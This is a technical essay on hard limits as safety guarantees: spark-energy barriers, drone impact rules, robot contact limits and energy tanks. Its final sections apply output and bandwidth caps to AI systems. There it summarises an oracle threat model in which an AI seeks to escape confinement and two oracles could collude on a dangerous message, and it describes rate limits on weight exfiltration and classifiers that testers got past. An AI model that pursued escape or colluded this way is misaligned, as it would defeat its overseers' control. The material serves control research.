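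The certificate therefore doesn't depend on any assumption about the program that controls the plant. A faulty program, or a planner that looks for loopholes, can apply any voltage up to that maximum and still can't send enough energy down the cable to cause an igniting spark. The energy limit already works here in the way the proposal requires. The standard also requires makers to seal the barrier so that nobody can replace the parts that limit the energy.

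Devices from different makers can work together because their certificates list the values an engineer needs to check. The supply's certificate gives the highest voltage, current and power it can deliver, and the most capacitance and inductance that anyone may connect to it. The device's certificate gives the highest voltage, current and power it can safely receive, and its own capacitance and inductance. The engineer checks that the supply's voltage, current and power don't exceed the device's limits, and that the total capacitance and total inductance of the device and cable don't exceed the supply's limits.

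Suppose a 28-volt barrier for hydrogen, which allows 83 nanofarads, supplies a 5-nanofarad sensor through 300 metres of cable at 0.2 nanofarads a metre. The total is 65 nanofarads, which is within the limit. But a coil and a capacitor can both feed the same spark. If the sensor has more than 1 per cent of both the permitted inductance and the permitted capacitance, the simplest rule halves both limits. The capacitance limit then falls to 41.5 nanofarads, which restricts the cable to about 180 metres.

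Supplies that are safe on their own can also be dangerous when connected to each other. A common barrier supplies 28 volts through 300 ohms, so it delivers at most 93 milliamperes. Two of them in parallel can deliver 187 milliamperes. The limit for hydrogen at that voltage is 180 milliamperes even without a safety factor, so a technician who joins the two cables by mistake has made a circuit that may ignite hydrogen.

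### What the cap costs

That common barrier supplies at most 0.65 watts, which is enough for a pressure sensor and its transmitter but not for most motors. This is less than a hundredth of the laboratory arm's 100-watt limit. At 0.65 watts, the earlier 98-joule lift would take two and a half minutes, even if the arm itself weighed nothing. Robots for such places therefore usually have other protection for their motors, such as a casing strong enough to contain an explosion or one filled with gas under pressure.

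The standard can allow a useful power supply despite a tiny ignition energy because it limits the energy that can come out at one point in one spark, not the total energy. At 0.65 watts, a barrier passes 2,340 joules in an hour, enough to ignite hydrogen 58 million times. But Cawley found that sparks in circuits with only resistors lasted about 5 microseconds, and in that time 0.65 watts delivers about 3 microjoules. A limit on concentration can therefore pass the test that the laboratory's energy budget failed, if engineers know which points could spark.

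Lower voltages allow more power. At 15 volts the hydrogen table allows 900 milliamperes with the safety factor, or 3.4 watts, but the larger current greatly reduces the permitted inductance, so the cables have to be short.

A later approach interrupts the spark instead of preventing it. When a wire breaks, the current changes abruptly as the spark begins, but the gas ignites only if the spark lasts long enough. A supply that detects the change and switches off within a few microseconds can deliver much more power in normal use. The German company Pepperl+Fuchs developed such a system, called DART, and the IEC published a technical specification for the method in 2015. Suppliers quote up to about 50 watts over short cables and much less over long ones, partly because the signal of a break a kilometre away and the supply's response take about 12 microseconds in total to travel along the cable.

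The gain requires a more complicated argument. A resistor limits current because of what it is made of, while a spark detector has to detect every dangerous spark and act in time. The 2023 edition of the standard moved slightly in the same direction by permitting active semiconductor current limiters at level "ia", provided engineers also assess the burst of energy that gets through before the limiter reacts.

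### Drones that fly over people

Aviation rules use energy limits to protect people on the ground. In 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted four categories of drones that may fly over people. Category 1 covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams). A Category 2 drone must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) on impact. The Category 3 limit is 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules), and the rules restrict where these drones may fly. Category 4 drones need a full airworthiness certificate. The first three categories also forbid exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

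Under European rules, a class C1 drone must either transmit less than 80 joules to a human head when it hits at terminal velocity, the steady speed it reaches in a long fall, or weigh less than 900 grams. Either way, its top speed in level flight is limited to 19 metres per second.

The European limit is more than five times the American limit for Category 2, although people are equally vulnerable to head injury in both places. The American figure matches one the FAA already used for debris from rocket launches, and the European figure is close to an old military threshold for dangerous fragments. Unlike the hydrogen limit, neither is a measured boundary between harmless and harmful.

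A limit on the drone's own energy would leave little room for useful flight. A rigid 1-kilogram object reaches the Category 2 figure of 15 joules after falling 1.5 metres. A 250-gram drone flying at 19 metres per second has 45 joules, three times that figure, yet it qualifies for Category 1 on weight alone. The FAA avoids part of the problem by regulating injury instead of energy in flight, so a maker can qualify a heavier drone if it is soft, falls slowly or carries a parachute.

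The injury research supports that choice. In tests published in 2017 by ASSURE, a group of US universities, researchers dropped a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter, and wood and steel blocks of the same weight, on the head of a crash-test dummy. Each hit at about 15 metres per second, with about 140 joules of energy. The estimated chance of a serious head injury was well under 1 per cent for the drone and close to 100 per cent for the blocks. The drone bent and slid off, so it transferred less energy to the head, and more slowly.

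Energy can also understate the danger. A paintball carries about 12 joules, less than the Category 2 limit, but can destroy an eye. Researchers who study blunt injuries therefore also consider the contact area and the mass and thickness of the body part hit. The rules still use energy because manufacturers can test it and inspectors can check it. Separate clauses cover the worst exceptions, for example by banning exposed blades.

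Recent changes to drone rules rely more on weight and location than on energy. The FAA's August 2025 proposal for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds and control the risk to people mostly through requirements based on the population density below and the aircraft's reliability. Britain introduced its own class marks on 1 January 2026 and began requiring a test for pilots of drones weighing 100 grams or more.

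### Accident records

Cawley reported that the factor of 1.5 had proved adequate over 30 years of use in American mines, but he gave no count of accidents. There doesn't seem to be a public register that compares ignitions by certified circuits with their hours of use. Even a record with no ignitions would be weaker evidence than it looks, because an explosion needs gas and a fault at the same time, and most certified devices are in clean air nearly all the time.

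Drones have a shorter record, and most of the known injuries don't test the 15-joule limit because they involve flights outside the energy categories. In 2015 a small drone clipped a tree, and its propeller blinded a British toddler in one eye. In December 2024 a drone from a light show in Orlando, Florida, hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest, and he needed heart surgery.

### What the certificates assume

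Intrinsic safety and the drone rules both set the harm threshold for a named class of surroundings. The limit applies to any device, whatever it contains, but only in those surroundings. A 28-volt supply certified for ethylene may deliver 299 milliamperes, but hydrogen can ignite from 180 milliamperes. If hydrogen leaks into an ethylene plant, the certificate no longer covers the situation, even though the device is unchanged. Mixtures are harder to classify. The Energy Institute's *Predictions of minimum spark ignition energy and quenching distances* (2002) was written because engineers had to decide how much hydrogen a stream of hydrocarbon gas may contain before it requires hydrogen-certified equipment.

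The energy limit also depends on the surrounding air. The standard covers normal atmospheric conditions, with extra requirements for pressures from 60 to 110 kilopascals. Adding oxygen to its hydrogen test mixture lowers the reference current for ignition from 30 milliamperes to 20, which uses up the whole safety factor. The limit therefore does not account for an oxygen cylinder leaking near a certified device. For drones, the limit depends on who is hit. ASSURE's dummy represented an average-sized man, so a threshold measured on it is a poor guide to the risk for a child.

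So the certificates move the uncertainty from the machine to its surroundings, which someone still has to identify correctly. This often helps, because a planner could drive a plant's thousands of devices in endless ways, but the plant handles a limited number of gases, and its engineers usually know which ones. It helps less when a robot moves between rooms, or when a planner can open a valve and change the gas around the equipment.

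The certificates also cover only the listed ways that harm can occur. Intrinsic safety limits sparks and heat from electrical circuits, so it does not stop a steel tool from striking a spark on concrete. The drone limits apply only to the impact, but the battery can also burn. In a 250-gram drone, it typically holds about 65,000 joules, more than 4,000 times the Category 2 limit.

The limits on circuits also don't cover the charged gripper from the laboratory fire, because its charge came from rubbing and not from the supply. But the gripper is on the list. IEC's general requirements for explosive atmospheres include a clause on electrostatic charge on external plastic parts, which applies to intrinsically safe devices. An inspector who followed it would have questioned the plastic gripper, because engineers already knew when the clause was written that plastic can hold a charge.

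## Experiments with robots held to force and energy limits

Most industrial robots work inside cages, but a growing number share a workspace with people and can touch them. Like the drone rules, the standards for these robots limit the force or energy that reaches the human body. Researchers have also measured how much the limits reduce speed and the number of completed tasks, so the experiments are direct evidence on whether one limit can rule out a harm and still allow a useful plan.

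### Where the contact limits come from

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. It lists the largest force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace these values to earlier German recommendations on minor injuries and to a study at the University of Mainz. The Mainz researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one, so the specification allows at least twice the force for contacts shorter than half a second.

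ISO copied these limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, its revised safety standard for industrial robot applications. The revision also applies the term "collaborative" only to a whole application, including the tool and the task, and no longer to a robot alone.

A blunt object causes pain before it causes injury, so a pain limit is a cautious harm threshold. Injury thresholds in joules exist, but they come mostly from post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which reveal little about bruises and small cuts. The Mainz study is also limited because it tested only healthy adults and slow contact, and the specification states that its values may change as better data arrive.

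### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

A speed limit is easier to enforce than a force limit, because the robot can obey it before it touches anyone. The specification therefore models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are m_R for the robot and m_H for the body part, and the spring, with stiffness k, stands for skin and muscle. The force is greatest when the spring is most compressed, and at that moment both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives the energy in the spring as ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before impact and

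μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(kμ).

If engineers have a permitted pressure instead of a force, they multiply it by the contact area to get F. The specification's derivation assumes the two bodies don't bounce apart, but Zanella and colleagues show that the limit doesn't depend on this assumption, because any bounce comes after the force has peaked.

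In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) calculated that their robot arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact. The specification gives a human forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, which is more than the forearm itself weighs because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. It also gives the forearm a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and allows a force of up to 160 newtons in slow contact or 320 in brief contact. At 320 newtons, the tissue stores 320²/(2 × 40,000), or 1.28, joules. The reduced mass of the robot arm and forearm is 1.36 kilograms, so the robot arm may hit the forearm at up to 1.37 metres per second. It carries 4 joules at that speed, but most of this is still kinetic energy when the force peaks.

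If the forearm lies against a table, it can't recoil, and all of the robot arm's energy goes into the tissue. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating this case separately, by setting m_H to infinity and using the limit for slow contact. This lowers the permitted energy to 0.32 joules and the permitted speed to 0.39 metres per second.

The gap between the speeds allowed against a free and a trapped forearm is wider for a heavier robot. An arm with an effective mass of 100 kilograms may hit a free forearm at 1.14 metres per second, but a trapped one at only 0.08 metres per second. The limit for a free forearm is only a little lower than the light arm's because the forearm is knocked away before the heavy arm delivers much of its energy. But the heavy arm carries 65 joules at that speed, and Zanella and colleagues warn that the remaining energy can push the person into something else.

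These speeds are only as accurate as the estimate of the robot's mass. ISO's simple rule adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, although the mass felt in a collision changes with the arm's posture. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force-measuring device. The force varied by more than 100 per cent across the workspace and was greater low down and close to the robot's base. ISO's formulas overestimated the force in some places and underestimated it in others, so a speed limit based on them does not guarantee that the force stays within its limit.

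Test equipment can also give force readings that are too low. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a UR10e robot collided with either hanging buckets, which recoil like a free arm, or a fixed device that simulates trapping. The researchers had to put foam on the fixed device to keep the robot's safety controller from interrupting the test. They estimate that the foam cut the measured force by about 20 per cent, so a reading of 100 newtons would be about 125 without the foam.

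### Sharp tools

Pressure explains why a sharp tool needs a much lower limit. If the contact area shrinks to a tenth, the permitted force and speed also fall to a tenth, and the permitted energy falls to a hundredth. For the forearm, that is about 0.013 joules. Injury tests give a similar figure. Thumm and colleagues collected these limits, in joules, for a robot that touches someone with a blunt surface, an edge or a wedge:

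| Body part | Blunt surface | Edge, body part trapped | Edge, free to recoil | Wedge, free to recoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 2.0 |
| Forearm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 2.0 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The limits for blunt contact come from a draft of ISO 10218-2, and most of those for sharp contact come from injury tests on substitutes for human skin. Thumm and colleagues report that, in tests on trapped samples, ISO's limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp objects. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports that, in experiments on surrogate hands, critical skin injuries began at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the struck part could recoil than when it was trapped.

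In the table, the energy limit for a wedge striking a free hand is four times the limit for a blunt surface, because the wedge limit marks the onset of serious skin injury and the blunt limit marks the onset of pain. Engineers therefore have to decide which harm they want to prevent before they can compare a limit with its threshold.

### What the limits cost in speed

Thumm and colleagues built a filter, SARA shield, that checks a robot's movements against these energies. In each control cycle it plans the next short movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It calculates every position the robot and the person could reach in that time, and checks whether they could touch and whether the robot could trap a body part against a table or another part of itself. If the robot's kinetic energy is below the limit for every possible contact, the movement goes ahead. Otherwise the robot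 carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

To measure the cost, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated a robot doing pick-and-place work in the same space under different safety rules. The results are shares of the path that an unrestricted robot would have covered:

| Safety rule | Knowledge of the person it uses | Path covered |
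|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the base | distance | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | none | 38.5% |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible | position and top speed | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 metres per second if anyone is within 0.73 metres | distance | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, every contact treated as trapping | position and top speed | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | position, top speed and whether trapping is possible | 92.6% |

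The constant speed cap is closest to the proposal to certify coarse limits, because it uses no model of the person. It reduced the robot's progress by more than 60 per cent, and was still too high to be safe in every case. At 0.25 metres per second, a 4.26-kilogram arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, which is more than the limit for a blunt contact with the face and over six times the limit for an edge against a trapped hand. SARA shield performed almost as well with sharp tools, at 92.5 per cent, because most of the possible contacts left the person free to recoil.

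The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary robot, so they never reacted to its movements. In a live trial with a moving arm, the robot made 93.7 per cent of its unrestricted progress under SARA shield and 55.9 per cent under the rule that stops it before contact. Both figures were close to the simulated ones.

Thumm and colleagues also pressed the arm against a certified force-measuring device five times for each of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They then had the arm hit pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms about 145 times in all and used the height of each swing to calculate the energy transferred, which was always below the set limit. The pendulum test is weaker evidence than it appears, because a pendulum takes up all of the arm's energy only if the collision is perfectly elastic and the two masses are equal. An arm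 with too much energy could therefore still have produced a low swing. At the higher speeds the measured energy was well below the limit, which Thumm and colleagues suggest may mean that the collisions weren't elastic.

The guarantee also assumes that a tracking system measures the person's position within a known error and that no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. Someone who lunges to catch a falling vial can move faster than that. Most of the speed that SARA shield recovers therefore depends on a world model of the person, which can leave something out just as a model of the bench can.

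### How an energy tank works

An energy tank needs no model of the person. It is a number in the robot's software that starts at a chosen budget and falls whenever the motors do work. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* gives a version for a controller that acts in short steps. Let e be the energy left in the tank, w the motor torques and q the joint angles. After step k,

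e(k+1) = e(k) − max(0, w(k)·[q(k+1) − q(k)]).

Multiplying torque by the change in angle gives the work done by the motors. The result is exact if the torque stays constant during the step and the position sensors sit at the motors. The software passes the controller's commands through unchanged until e falls to a small minimum, then sets the torques to zero.

Suppose one joint applies 2 newton-metres and turns by 0.05 radians in each step of a fiftieth of a second. It does 0.1 joules of work per step, so an energy tank that starts with 3 joules empties after 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Summed over all steps, the motors' work can't exceed the tank's starting energy by more than the work of one step, whatever the controller commands. The *max* in the equation keeps the tank from refilling when the arm's own weight drives the motors backwards. Many other tanks allow refilling, which weakens the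 bound.

The task energy is the smallest starting budget with which a robot can finish a task, and it corresponds to the task requirement R. The same work suggests measuring it by running a trained controller 100 times and taking the highest energy consumption. A tank filled slightly above this level also serves as an alarm, since it empties only if something unusual happens. But this maximum is an estimate, and a rare legitimate run could need more energy.

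Engineers can easily put too much energy in a tank. A tank limits the robot only once it is empty, so a budget of a million joules satisfies the formal definition of passivity without making anyone safer. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022) warns that people often confuse passivity with safety. Even a modest budget can be too large. If an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms turned 6 joules into motion all at once, it would reach 1.7 metres per second, above the 1.37 permitted for a free forearm. A power limit of half a watt would spread the same 6 joules over 12 seconds.

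Zanella and colleagues describe one tank with a formal guarantee that can enforce a strict upper limit on energy or power, but not on both at once, which makes it difficult to show that a robot complies with ISO/TS 15066. Another design has springs in its control software, and engineers have to subtract the energy those springs can store from the safe limit before they fill the tank.

A tank also counts only the energy that passes through the motors. If a person pushes the arm or its own weight pulls it down, the arm gains speed without drawing energy from the tank. Setting the torques to zero may make a raised arm fall unless brakes or a separate controller hold it. Some newer tanks also count outside energy, if the software can measure it.

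*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) uses the permitted energy F²/2k to connect energy tanks to the contact limits. Thumm and colleagues object that such a controller ignores where the person is and what kind of contact is possible, so it must always use the strictest limit. According to *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), current controllers also change the torque only after the robot's energy has exceeded its budget. This delay matters most for fast arms. An arm that pushes with 100 newtons at 1.37 metres per second gains 1.4 joules in a hundredth of a second, about as much as a forearm is allowed to absorb.

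### Learned policies under an energy budget

Engineers can also use a virtual energy tank to limit the energy a neural network policy spends. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* tested this in simulation with a robot arm that another group had already trained to open doors. The researchers measured the energy the task required, then applied an outside force strong enough to empty a tank of that size. The tank kept the arm's energy use within the budget without retraining the policy, whereas energy use could grow without limit when there was no tank. The result covers only energy use, so it doesn't show how much the tank reduced the arm's success at opening doors.

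In the same work, a learner was trained to swing a simulated pendulum upright and keep it there, with and without an energy budget during training. The unrestricted learner sometimes used almost 50 times as much energy as the restricted one. Both reached the same final score and accuracy. The restricted learner took longer because training runs ended whenever it used up its budget, but its final policy used less energy.

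Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, set a harder task, in which an arm had to find its way out of a maze by touch alone. They trained policies in simulation under energy budgets of 4 to 10 joules, and in some cases a limit on power as well. They tested selected policies under the same limits as in training, in 100 runs for each of three random starting points:

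| Limits in training and testing | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| None on energy or power | 100% |
| 8 joules | 99.3% |
| 4 joules | 91.3% |
| 8 joules and 0.7 watts | 62% |

The 62 per cent is an average over three policies whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so the size of the power limit's effect is uncertain. Part of the loss came from the test's rule of ending a run at the first violation. Zhang and colleagues next added a filter that reduced the trained policies' excessive commands instead of ending the run. It had an energy budget of 6 joules and a power limit of half a watt. With the filter, the policy trained without energy limits and the policies trained with 4 or 8 joules all completed the maze in the simulated tests. Without it, the unrestricted policy consistently broke the power limit. The policy trained with 4 joules used the least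 energy but took longer.

The filter's 6 joules don't strictly limit the total energy the arm can deliver. The policy controls how stiffly the arm holds its target position, and work done by this artificial spring draws energy from the tank. When the tank is empty, the filter only stops the policy from making the spring stiffer, so the policy can still move the target and the spring can still pull the arm after it. Zhang and colleagues designed the tank to keep the robot stable in contact, so the robot's success rates can't be used to estimate how much a cap on all the energy delivered would reduce success.

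On a real Franka Panda arm, each policy trained with an energy limit finished the maze in all three runs. The policy trained without one finished two and pushed too hard at a corner in the third, although the energy filter was running. Three successes in three runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the difference is weak evidence that training with the limit helped. The failed run shows that an energy filter doesn't replace a limit on force.

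### Vision-language-action models and humanoids

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a journal survey, points out that safety checks on text don't establish whether a movement respects the limits of the robot or its surroundings. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. The survey recommends checking whether each proposed action is physically feasible and adding hardware safeguards.

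*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026), a preprint by the founder of the company STATE16, describes one such check, which tests whether proposed movements fit the speeds, accelerations and responses of a simple pushing task. In the experiments, Or trained small prediction models on recorded data and created invalid proposals by distorting real movements, for example by delaying the motors' response. The check blocked 87 to 89 per cent of the invalid proposals and kept average progress at 99.8 per cent of its original level. Checking only the shape of the movement was little better than chance, because the commands paired with a smooth path may be unable to produce it.

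These results come from replayed data, without a physical robot, contact forces or a large vision-language-action model. The 11 to 13 per cent of invalid proposals that got through would matter more with a planner that searches for them. The check tests whether a robot can perform a movement, not whether the movement is safe, so a punch within the robot's speed limit would pass.

In *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) of the company SafePi.ai propose correcting a model's commands so that they always fall within a safe range, and handing control to a simpler program near the edge of that range. They derive the range from a list of known hazards, so it could miss an unlisted one. They have not yet tested the design.

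Most published measurements of contact force come from conventional robot arms, and the open literature seems to have no comparable ones for humanoids. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI sued the company, alleging among other things that its robots could hit hard enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Outsiders can't check the claim about force without the test data.

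Most of these safety systems also assume that a robot is safe once it stops, which doesn't hold for humanoids. SARA shield relies on a stationary arm as its safe state, and Thumm and colleagues leave humanoids to future work. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up holds about 530 joules relative to the floor. If an empty energy tank cut the torque to its legs, it would fall and release most of that energy. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

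### Light, heavy and sharp loads

The contact limits apply to the energy of the moving arm, not to the total it uses over a task. The 98 joules for lifting a 10-kilogram load by a metre therefore don't break them if the arm moves slowly enough. The task requirement becomes the kinetic energy needed to finish on time, and with the forearm limits from the injury tests, the highest speeds in metres per second are:

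| Effective mass of arm and load | Blunt surface | Edge, forearm free | Edge, forearm trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 kilograms | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 50 kilograms | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

If a job requires moving parts at half a metre per second, the light arm needs 0.53 joules. The limit with a blunt surface is 1.3 joules, so one fixed limit can prevent the harm and allow the work. The heavy arm needs 6.25 joules, almost five times that limit. If the light arm has an exposed edge, it still needs 0.53 joules, but the limit for a trapped forearm is 0.02 joules.

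For heavy and sharp loads, a fixed speed cap either is unsafe or makes the robot very slow. If progress falls in proportion to speed, a cap of 0.10 metres per second would leave the robot in Thumm and colleagues' simulation with about 15 per cent of its unrestricted progress. SARA shield avoided most of that loss, but it needed the person's position as an input.

Engineers can also raise the energy limit by putting a blunt cover over an edge. For a trapped forearm, the cover raises the limit from 0.02 to 1.3 joules, whether or not a camera sees the person. This works while the robot carries a knife but not while it cuts, because any limit on force or energy that lets a blade slice raw meat would also let it slice a hand.

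## Limits on what an AI system may output, tested and in use

Engineers can put a hard cap on the number of bits an AI system outputs, even if the system only answers questions and has no motors whose force they could limit. The cap is useful only if a good answer fits within it.

### How few bits a useful answer takes

A yes-or-no answer takes one bit. Specifying a protein of 300 amino acids takes about 1,300 bits, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids and log₂ 20 is about 4.3. The information in text is harder to measure, since readers can often predict a letter from the ones before it. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage and estimated from their errors that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. A page of 3,000 characters therefore holds roughly 1,800 to 3,900 bits. The weights of a large AI model, the trained numbers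 that determine how it behaves, can fill a terabyte.

| Output | Bits | Time to send at a million bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | a millionth of a second |
| One choice from a list of 1,024 | 10 | ten millionths of a second |
| Protein of 300 amino acids | about 1,300 | about a thousandth of a second |
| Page of English | about 1,800 to 3,900 | 2 to 4 thousandths of a second |
| Terabyte of model weights | 8 × 10¹² | 93 days |

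An answer needs fewer bits if the recipient already has most of it. A chemist who wants to improve a known 300-residue protein by changing five amino acids needs about 55 bits, 34 to pick the five positions and 21 to pick the replacements.

Shannon's figure is an average over ordinary English, but a hard bit cap must account for every string the channel allows. If a system may send any 3,000 characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard, the cap is about 20,000 bits rather than 3,000. Engineers could get closer to Shannon's figure by making the system send a compressed code that a fixed program expands into English, although an unusually worded page might then exceed the cap.

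Some harmful messages are much shorter than a compressed page of English. The nine-digit vault code takes 30 bits, so a cap that allows a compressed page allows the code a hundred times over. Some useful answers are shorter than 30 bits, but most of them are choices among options that people have already prepared.

### Oracles that choose from a prepared list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) builds a safety proposal around such choices. An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The paper's model pessimistically assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escaping its confinement above any other reward, and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its escape. Under these assumptions, an oracle that is free to send any output will send one that lets it escape.

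A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. If no answer on the list leads to escape, the oracle gets the most reward by answering well. The shortest useful list contains only yes and no. For richer questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter messages. This length, in bits, is the harm threshold H, and someone has to estimate it without having seen such a message.

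The guarantee depends more on the list than the counting bound does. Under the counting bound, each extra bit at most doubles the probability of harm, but if the designers wrongly include a single answer that leads to escape, the oracle in this model will choose it every time.

In one example, the list names the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle picks the share it predicts will do best over the next week. Its reward is 1 if that share does best and 0 if it does worst, with the other ranks spaced evenly between. With 1,024 companies, the answer takes 10 bits.

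An oracle must aim only for the reward for its current answer, because one that also aims for later rewards could give a series of answers that are safe one by one but dangerous together. The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for half of the answer and another for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check one half before they ask for the other. To find a single fault in a cable with 1,024 segments, for example, engineers can ask one oracle to name a block of 32 segments, test the block, reward the oracle and shut it down, and only then ask another oracle for the segment. If people can't judge either half until they have both, the two oracles would gain by delivering the halves of a dangerous message.

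Escape is the only harm in the model, but a short answer can do damage in other ways. If investors trust the oracle, the share it names may rise because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this design is worst suited to questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by giving it as the answer. They recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

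Another design, the counterfactual oracle, has no limit on answer length. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system compares it with what later happens. The oracle gets a reward only in those cases, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader. In a test, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits depended partly on any published prediction. Its error fell to zero for the predictions nobody read, but not for the published ones, because it had learned to predict a world in which nobody reads the answer. Unlike a cap on length, which limits the oracle whatever it pursues, this design relies on the oracle pursuing the reward its designers intended.

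A cap on answers does not limit the other ways an AI system could affect the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) studies a system that loses reward for making the world differ from how it would have been if nobody had switched the system on. This penalty would also discourage useful answers, so one version exempts the content of the system's message. Armstrong and Levinstein note that this version blocks other routes and confines the risk to the message, which "can still be very dangerous". The penalty with this exemption would therefore complement a cap on answers, although nobody has yet built it.

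Another version exempts only a successful result. Suppose the system recommends one of a thousand shares, and people later announce that this share did better than all the others. A random choice would have earned that announcement once in a thousand times, so the penalty compares the actual world with one in which people got lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the system as a "probability pump", which makes an outcome more likely when it could have happened anyway. Raising the probability from one in a thousand to near certainty takes about 10 bits, so a 10-bit cap would allow the advice.

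### Limits on data leaving a computer system

The difference in size between useful and harmful outputs is greatest when the harm is the theft of model weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. One of them, which it describes as more experimental, limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights.

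If outgoing data is rate-limited, a thief can take at most the rate multiplied by the time until detection. At a million bits per second, a thief who goes unnoticed for a day can take at most 8.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 1 per cent of a terabyte. This holds however the thief got in, provided the data leaves through the limited connections. Anthropic expects the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the model weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who has badly compromised its other systems.

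The limit leaves ample room for text. At the usual 8 bits a character, a page takes 24,000 bits, so the same connection carries about 40 pages a second. But the margin shrinks as a service grows. If a million people each receive a page a minute, the service sends 400 million bits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in less than six hours. A large developer therefore can't rely on one cap for all its traffic and needs much lower limits for everything except its customers' text.

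In 2025 Anthropic called these controls preliminary and said it would keep improving them. Its announcement gives neither the rate limit nor the size of the weights, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also said that introducing the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which is useful because a rate limit covers only the channels that engineers know about. It said it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. It designed the protections against criminals, terrorists and ordinary corporate spies, but not against state-backed attackers or employees with continuing access to the weights.

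A cap on length does much less against harmful text. The same set of protections is meant to keep the model from helping people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. After consulting experts, Anthropic concluded that most of this help would come through long processes with repeated questions, so it did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

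A cap on length would not separate long harmful help from legitimate laboratory work, which also involves long processes and repeated questions. A page of harmful instructions and a page of ordinary ones take about the same number of bits, so R and H are nearly equal. Anthropic instead uses classifiers, which are language models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block them based on their content. It trained them on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Unlike a bit cap, a classifier depends on a description of the harm and can miss what the description leaves out. Anthropic reports that testers found a small number of ways past the classifiers and says it has remedies for them.

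### Agents that call tools

Many AI systems now work as agents, which call tools to read files, run programs and send messages. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) proposes a bound on what an agent can leak, based on the number of outputs it can reach. Metere, a consultant writing about his own software framework, places a filter between the language model and its tools. The filter passes a call only if its type is on a declared list, and otherwise returns a refusal.

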